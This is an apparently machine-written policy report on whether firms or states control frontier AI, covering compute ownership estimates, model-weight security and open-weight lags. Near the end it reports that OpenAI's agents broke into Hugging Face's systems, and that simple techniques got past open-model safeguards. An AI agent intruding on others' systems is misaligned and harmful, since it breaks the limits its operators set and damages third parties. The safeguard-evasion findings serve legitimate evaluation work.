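# Where frontier AI capability resides: firms, states or both

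## What would it mean to hold frontier AI capability?

Frontier AI capability is the ability to produce and run AI models at or near the highest level of general performance of their time. A few private developers train these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These developers depend on chips, sites, staff and customers that governments can license or forbid, so observers disagree about whether the capability belongs to the firms, to the states whose laws bind them, or to both. In June 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of a class that only a few firms had ever trained. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company switched it off for everybody that night.

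### How a frontier model comes about

Frontier models require specialised chips. Firms such as Nvidia design them, and contract manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan, make them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article on how far states can build their own AI, identifies Taiwanese fabrication and advanced lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) as chokepoints for both the United States and China. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

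The processors go into data centres. Some developers own theirs, while others rent from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that owns very large data centres and sells access to them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual working unit at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. The developer also hires researchers and engineers. It can direct their work but can't stop them from resigning. In the estimates Woodward and Rogoyski collect, research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and processors for about half to two-thirds.

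The developer then trains the model. Its staff and outside data workers gather examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. Post-training refines the model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power but a great deal of labour. The developer makes the decisions throughout, although if it rents its data centre, someone else owns the machines.

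Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model shares the weights only with authorised hosts and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so it controls the next version but not the copies that others have downloaded. Before release, the developer usually adds filters, web access and a chat window to turn a model, such as GPT-5, into a product, such as ChatGPT, which it continues to update. In the United States, no government ordinarily carries out any of these steps.

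### Six powers under one word

People who say that a party "controls" AI may have any of six powers in mind.

- To build is to produce the next frontier model. Anthropic built Fable 5.
- To run is to operate an existing model. A bank with the right hardware can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and use it without Moonshot's consent.
- To change is to alter how a model behaves. A hospital can train a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images so that it handles scans better.
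- To withhold is to keep a model one has from others. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to all users and restricted its sister model, Mythos 5, to the partners in a programme named Glasswing, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) recounts.
- To stop is to end or prevent someone else's building, running or releasing. The order of 12 June did this by means of an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to a foreign place or person. The restriction lasted until 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced.
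- To take is to acquire the model, or the means of making it, against the holder's will. A state that seized a developer's data centres and installed its own managers would be taking in this sense. So would a thief who copied the weights, though the thief would leave the owner's copy where it was.

An actor can easily hold one of these powers without the others. Moonshot AI can train a successor to Kimi K3, but it gave up the power to withhold the present version when it published the weights. An order to Moonshot would not affect the copies on other people's machines. The US Commerce Department could stop the use of Fable 5 by letter, but doing so gave it neither a copy of the model nor a team able to train the next one.

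*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a different division, between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. It finds that different parties hold these three, with no structure connecting them. The six powers above leave out checking because, as the paper explains, independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop anything, so their findings have effect only when somebody with another power acts on them. The paper also distinguishes institutional control, the subject here, from technical control, meaning whether anyone can in fact monitor or halt an AI system once it is running. A government or a firm may have every legal right over a system that its engineers cannot contain.

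### Testing a claim to control

One can test a claim that A controls B in some matter by asking whether A can get the outcome it wants over B's objection, what A would have to spend or give up to get it, and how quickly A could do so.

Under the clause about objection, much of what looks like control does not count. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes a mid-2026 arrangement under which the US government would examine frontier models before their release. Companies took part voluntarily, so their cooperation is poor evidence of whether the government could have compelled them. The June order is better evidence, because Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed but was complying.

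The downsides of exercising power include what the actor loses by doing so and how others respond. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, Russia and China then spent tens of billions of dollars between them building their own systems or reviving old ones. A state that restricts access to a product, or keeps the ability to do so, gives its customers a reason to find alternatives.

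Speed matters most for the power to build. On the figures Woodward and Rogoyski use, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, but the leading developers will have moved on by the time it does. A government that could match today's frontier in three years has real power, but it can't build a model that is at the frontier when finished.

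The test also separates three things that lawyers and journalists often report together: what A may lawfully do, what A can bring about, and what A has done. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* draws a similar distinction within organisations between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. American export law illustrates these differences. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The government had clear legal power and used it, but the knowledge still spread through academic publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which among other things required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>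 computational operations. The Trump administration, as Chesterman notes, declined to enforce it, so nobody found out what the rule could achieve in practice. The statute behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, stayed in force, and the Commerce Department relied on it for the order against Anthropic.

Powers that someone has exercised against resistance should get the most weight, but an untested power should count for something where other parties have visibly changed their plans because of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and would have every laboratory publish the name of the person who can stop a system, the date from which the arrangement has applied, some figure that outsiders can measure, and either a record of a stop that somebody has exercised under observation or an admission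 that there has been none. This is a sound rule of evidence, but the GPS case suggests that it is too strict as an account of power, since governments spent heavily to escape a denial of service that might never have come.

### Who decides what nobody has settled

Contracts and statutes leave many decisions about a model open. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights of control, which are all the others. They define ownership as holding the residual rights, so the owner makes any decision the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book and later wants more. If the contract doesn't provide for another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

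A frontier developer holds extensive residual rights. A customer's contract may fix prices and permitted uses, but according to Chesterman, private firms decide internally what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Where law and contract leave those decisions open, the developer makes them as owner.

The formal model shows why it matters who has these rights. Two firms sign a contract at date 0, and their managers then make investments *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, such as effort, that are too complex to write into it. The manager of firm *i* receives a benefit *B<sub>i</sub>*[*a<sub>i</sub>*, *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>)], where *φ<sub>i</sub>* expresses how the production decisions at date 1, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, together affect that firm. The contract can't specify the *q*s in advance, so it only assigns ownership,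 and the owner of firm *i* chooses *q<sub>i</sub>* at date 1. The parties can still bargain then, and in the model they always reach the efficient decision, but the owner can refuse and therefore gets more of the gain. Each manager foresees this at date 0 and adjusts the investment.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the example of a power plant beside a coal mine. If the plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal instead of paying whatever the mine demands. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways of running it, because the new owner can veto her ideas or claim the proceeds. If she is indispensable, the plant also gains little from the purchase, since she can demand a huge rise before carrying out the order. The same limit applies to the power to take frontier AI capability. A new owner can hold data centres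 and weights, but researchers can leave, so a buyer or a government gains less from acquiring everything else the more the next model depends on particular people.

Hart concedes that the theory has a gap in its foundations. In principle, fully rational parties could write clauses that make ownership unnecessary, and his only reply is that he knows of no contract that contains them. The definition of residual control is useful even if economists never close that gap. A more serious limit for this report is that the definition gives owners only those rights "that the government or some other party has not taken by force". The model treats force as an exception and does not cover when a state will use it or what that will cost. Residual control therefore identifies who ordinarily decides, and we need the test of objection, cost and speed to find out whether a government can displace that decision.

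### Seats for the affected or for the capable

The answer bears on who should write the rules for frontier AI. One view is that everyone the technology affects should have a say in them. Participation is currently much narrower. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. He supports wider participation on grounds of equity and because communities experience the technology differently, but he thinks the strongest reason is practical. As with climate change or pandemics, a regime that leaves out most of the world may not work, because companies and malicious actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply.

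The other view gives seats, and the duties that go with them, to those who hold the capability. Its appeal is that the participants could carry out what they agreed. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed themselves to bring their own digital legislation into line with international law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights, and the firms that build frontier models had promised nothing. The record of the talks on autonomous weapons counts against this view. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A body made up only of capability holders would consist of the parties with the most to lose from strict rules.

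Anyone who takes the second view must first say who the holders are, and the literature is less clear on this than it looks. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier", and they call the United States and China "producer states", although by their own account firms do the producing. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic qualified as a capability holder if the term means a party that can build frontier AI, and the US government qualified if it means a party that can coerce the builder.

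## Who owns the computing power, and who uses it?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but two of the leading developers own very little of it. Anthropic, one of the two, decides which models to build, but nearly all the chips it uses belong to Amazon, Google and other firms that rent out data centres. One of these firms, as well as a government, might therefore be able to stop Anthropic from building its models.

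Researchers compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in 8 bits) that a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU, Google's own AI chip, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These speeds are the makers' specifications, and chips in use usually run well below them.

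### From public laboratories to company data centres

In 2019 the largest AI machines belonged to governments. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tracked who has owned such machines since then. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that has chips suited to AI training and, when it starts up, at least 1% of the leading system's performance. They ran automated web searches for each twelve-day window from 2019 onwards, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. They added machines from the Top500 list of supercomputers and from Epoch's records of notable models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. After removing planned, doubtful and duplicate entries, they had 470 systems for the ownership analysis.

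Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership made up the rest. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years. Epoch AI gives similar annual rates for all installed capacity, 2.7-fold for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector.

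The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues found 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. These gaps matter less for the public-private split than for other comparisons, because governments tend to announce their machines and companies often don't disclose theirs. The private share is therefore more likely to be above 80% than below.

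Two machines give an idea of the scale. Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the dataset in 2022 and 2023. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, was the largest known system in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues give these figures, with the H100-equivalents here based on 16-bit operations:

| | Frontier | Colossus | Colossus ÷ Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
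| H100-equivalents | 14,566 | 200,000 | 13.7 |
| Power | 40 MW | 300 MW | 7.5 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $600 million | $7 billion | 11.7 |

The power estimate for Colossus, about 313 megawatts, is 200,000 chips times 700 watts each, multiplied by 2.03 to include other server and network equipment and by 1.10 to include cooling and electrical losses. The cost estimates are rougher, and the true value could be three times higher or lower.

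The United States government has since built a better machine, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In March 2025 it was the largest known public system, with 22% of the performance of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. It also cost $600 million, or roughly $14,000 per H100-equivalent, against $35,000 for Colossus. National laboratories get large discounts on chips, and the comparison depends on the accuracy of the cost estimates, but it does not suggest that a public buyer must pay more. The government bought less computing power because it wanted a few machines for science, whereas companies were training commercial models and serving millions of customers. xAI has since planned to expand a second site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 32 times the capacity of El Capitan.

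### The owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI provides a more recent and more complete picture by starting from chip sales instead of sightings of machines. Its *Methodology* estimates how many AI chips the main suppliers have delivered, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, disclosed that the five largest hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. This method includes machines that nobody has announced, but it depends on analysts' judgements about who bought what.

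By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of it. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of those. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

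These holdings come from capital spending on a scale no public laboratory approaches. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, though not all of it on AI. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI spending for the year, including data-centre leases, power contracts and upkeep, at nearly $700 billion, a rate that would cover the price of El Capitan in under eight hours.

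The five companies can't pay for all of this out of income for much longer. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Outside investors and lenders are therefore helping to fund the data centres, and Epoch AI warns that it assigns ownership informally. For instance, investors share in some of xAI's sites, and a company may pledge a cluster as security for a loan. The lender could take the machines if the borrower defaults, but until then the borrower decides what runs on them.

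### Why China has 15% in one count and 5% in another

Pilz and colleagues estimated that China had 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Nine months later, by Epoch's count, Chinese companies owned about 5%. The two figures measure different things, and a decline in China's share explains only part of the gap.

Pilz and colleagues sort machines by location, while Epoch sorts chips by the buyer's nationality, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in the first and American in the second. The choice of unit matters more than this difference. China's 15% share is based on 16-bit operations. When Pilz and colleagues converted the same systems into H100-equivalents, using the shortest number format each chip can handle, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. That puts China's share at 11% at most, since these figures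 leave out the rest of the world. Its share is probably lower on this measure because more of the Chinese machines use chips that gain nothing from 8-bit arithmetic.

Gaps in the data probably inflate China's share further. Pilz and colleagues counted less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of all AI computing power by the end of 2025. Leaving out so large an American holding raises everyone else's share. They also counted only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which would lower China's share. But a comparison with an outside estimate of China's total computing power suggested that they had counted 10–20% of it, about the same proportion as elsewhere.

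The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. Chinese purchases did not keep pace, partly because tighter American export rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China.

Epoch's figure of just over 5% also left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

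The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. Epoch's researchers allow for anything from 10% to 80%, with a central guess of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The world total already included smuggled chips under other owners, so reassigning them to China raises its share without changing the total. The median estimate adds about three percentage points, bringing China's share to between 8% and 9%. The upper bound brings it to about 13%, still below the older figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the researchers added smuggled chips to the ownership data on 30 April, a few weeks after publishing the 5% figure.

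A range of 7–13% is therefore a better estimate of the Chinese-owned share of computing power at the end of 2025 than either headline number. It is a poor measure of the Chinese state's computing power, since "China" in Epoch's data means companies and other customers based there. It also excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, which American rules generally allow them to do. Those firms can therefore use more computing power than they own, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

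### Developers as tenants

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
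| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Itself, with some outside investors |

The evidence behind these rows differs in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result. For Anthropic, it relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That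 would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% as large. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold 20 million by then, but not all were running because installation takes time. If installation took three months, about 16 million would have been running, and the five would have used 38% of them. If it took six months, 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% and the five developers' combined share at probably under half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, scientific models and the recommendation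 systems that choose posts and advertisements.

A company can own a lot of computing power without devoting it to frontier models. Google owned almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but about half of Google's AI capacity went to its cloud business, including machines rented to Anthropic. Google's management decides how much goes to its own researchers and how much to their competitors.

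The tenants' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. As an illustration, Epoch's Josh You supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world total, and that their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's keeps tripling. They would then have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. After that, they could no longer grow by taking a larger share. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, which he thinks is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

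### What a landlord can do to a tenant

At the end of 2025, Amazon had about 470,000 H100-equivalents on one campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, and Anthropic was the sole or main user. That was about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total computing power. Amazon's staff could disconnect the campus in a day, even if the contract didn't allow it. Anthropic could sue, but a court might take months to rule, and in the meantime Anthropic would have to cut back on research or on service to customers.

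The landlord's power looks strong on objection and speed but weak on cost. The campus runs on Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designed, and Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for it. Epoch AI finds it plausible that Anthropic was using about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. If Anthropic left, Amazon would struggle to find another tenant of that size. It could also lose its share of the revenue from selling access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud. A landlord with Nvidia chips risks less because so many other customers want them. The hourly rental price of such a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

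No hyperscaler appears to have cut off a frontier developer, so this power remains untested. Hyperscalers can also put pressure on developers without breaching a contract. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts, which keep the same chips available to it for several years. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the developer has specific rights over those chips, while the hyperscaler keeps the residual rights to decide what to build next, who gets it, and whether to renew the contract. A company whose computing power quadruples in a year obtains three-quarters of its year-end capacity during that year. Some of this will already be under contract, but for the rest the hyperscaler can ask for a higher price or serve another customer first.

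Anthropic's deal with xAI, now part of SpaceX, shows how much a company will pay to get computing power quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice Anthropic's total cloud bill for 2025. As the owner, xAI could choose whether to train its own models on those machines or rent them to a competitor. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price.

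AI developers that rent computing power use several suppliers to limit the harm any one of them can do. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, in addition to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google in April and added CoreWeave. This protection is incomplete because software written for Amazon's Trainium chips needs work before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Nvidia's chips, and because other suppliers may have no spare capacity in a tight market.

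Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a cloud provider that ruined the AI company it supplies would also reduce the value of its own stake. But an investor with votes or a board seat can influence the company without changing its access to computing power. The terms between the two can also change quickly. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, but it received none after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Microsoft decides how much capacity to give that service, and OpenAI cannot move those chips to research.

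A developer could avoid renting computing power by building its own data centres, which xAI began doing early on. Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of TPUs for itself, and OpenAI is reportedly interested in owning chips too. But ownership is expensive. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so OpenAI would have needed about $72 billion to own the capacity that it rented for $16.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic's costs are also rising fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers now plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. A developer that borrows such sums becomes somewhat less dependent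 on the companies it rents from, but more dependent on its lenders.

### How private is a private data centre?

The ownership figures may make this computing power look more private than it is. A data centre needs land, planning permission and a connection to the grid, and public authorities have a say in all three. Many data centres also receive tax relief or other public support. Pilz and colleagues put a company's project in the mixed category only if a government supplied more than 25% of its funding. A company's data centre built with 20% public money therefore counts as entirely private, and even a valuable permit does not affect the classification.

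Outside the United States, governments are more openly involved. Epoch's data on planned systems list a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as a joint public and private project, along with large projects in Saudi Arabia and France. The Emirati firm G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies are to help operate it. If their sponsors complete these projects, the share of computing power in joint public and private projects will grow.

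Public involvement of this kind gives officials some power to stop projects, mostly before construction. A planning authority can refuse a site, and a grid operator can make a developer wait for years. This power should grow as computing systems get larger. If the trends identified by Pilz and colleagues continue, the leading system in 2030 will need nine gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they expect electricity to become the main constraint on growth. But developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A county or state that refuses a project can therefore do little more than send the investment elsewhere, though a national government would be harder to avoid.

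None of this lets officials choose which model runs in the building or who may use it. A government could obtain those rights by writing them into the terms of a grant or lease. Without such terms, the company that owns the machines and the tenant that rents them make those decisions. The objection is right about the power to prevent new capacity but mostly wrong about existing capacity.

Ownership figures can also understate the computing power available to public bodies, which can rent private machines. A university or ministry with no supercomputer can still train a model in a commercial cloud, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips even briefly is too expensive for most academic researchers. As companies come to own more of the leading machines, governments also know less about the computing power in their countries. When public laboratories ran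 those machines, officials knew their size and purpose. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure.

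## Who holds the model weights and the knowledge to build the next model?

A hyperscaler that rents machines to a developer usually also stores the developer's most valuable file, the weights of its latest model. The hyperscaler can't learn from the weights how to build a better model. The people who trained the model know the most about how to build one, and they work for the developer.

Weights are the stored result of training, while know-how is the ability to build the next model. It includes knowing what data to collect, which experiments are worth the computing power, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 has the weights but could not build the next model. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Google takes years of experience but not the weights.

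### Where the weights of a closed model sit

The developer of a closed model keeps copies of the weights wherever it trains the model or runs it for customers, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly in cloud companies' data centres. The developer decides which of its employees can read the weights. The cloud company controls the building and the hardware, but it may use the model only as the two companies have agreed.

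Most customers use the model over the internet, but a bank or a defence ministry may want it on its own network, perhaps one with no outside connection. The developer could deliver a sealed installation, which the customer can run but not open, or readable weights, which the customer can also retrain. Either way the developer gives up some control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what developers can do when they control access to a model: detect misuse, repair safeguards, choose who can use it and withdraw it. On a disconnected network the developer can do none of this without the customer's help, though it can still take legal action. Fable 5's customers lost access overnight in June because Anthropic was running the model for them. A customer with its own copy and its own chips could have carried on,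 lawfully or not, until a licence key expired or something broke.

However, a customer's copy of the weights falls behind newer models unless the developer updates it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 159 points. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A customer that installed GPT-5.5 Pro in April and got no updates would have been about 15 points behind seven months later, although the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone means the gap could be anywhere from 7 to 18 points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The developer can therefore put pressure on such a customer by withholding the next version.

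The newest model a developer sells may not be its best. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August and had no current plan to release.

### Guarding a file against a state

The weights of a large model can fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts its weights at about 1.56 terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a closed model of that size in about three and a half hours. If the defenders limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the copying would take about 144 days, and they would have a much better chance of noticing it.

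In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out what it would take to protect weights from thieves of different strengths. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with sample defences for each. A developer at SL3 should be able to disrupt criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 is meant to counter the routine operations of leading state agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as the level at which a developer could plausibly withstand even the top-priority operations of the most capable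 states.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, the third of RAND's security levels, which means that a determined state could probably get in. The developers themselves claim little more. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic says that its own security must protect against insiders, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For the industry, it recommends SL4, with protection against every insider up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security first among the areas where it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness.

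SL5 is still being developed. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that the laboratories were not on track to have even the option of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by more than 50 participants, including developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, to write a technical roadmap covering cyber attacks, physical break-ins, insiders and the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues published a first version of a standard in May 2026.

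RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the smaller problem of securing a data center that only runs trained models. The design divides the system into isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Researchers developing a new model would struggle to work in such a building because they change code and inspect results all day. A developer or a state could therefore probably protect a finished model from foreign spies sooner than it could protect the laboratory making the next one.

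### What open release gives away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without having to steal them. Neither the developer nor its host state can then recall the copies. UK AISI point out that users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. A government can still forbid companies to host or use the model, but it can enforce this only where it can find the copies. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Rule covered only the weights of closed models. The White House's newer voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

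Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that anyone who hosts the model can get around such safeguards. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison should be treated with some caution. But UK AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

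Some users are drawn to open models because nobody can recall, alter or discontinue a copy they have downloaded. They can also run it without sending data to its developer. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A European hospital worried about another order like the one of 12 June could keep using a model it had already downloaded.

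Those who hold a large model's weights may be unable to run it, because it needs so much hardware. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3 and describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it, Tom's Hardware reports. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more for heavy traffic. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

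### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between the release of the best open model and that of the first closed model to do as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the public release of the first closed model with a given score to the day an open model with the same score had its weights released. It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. Epoch AI did something similar with its own index, and CAISI and UK AISI ran their own tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent estimate for cyber tasks comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

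| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder, on CAISI's tests | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
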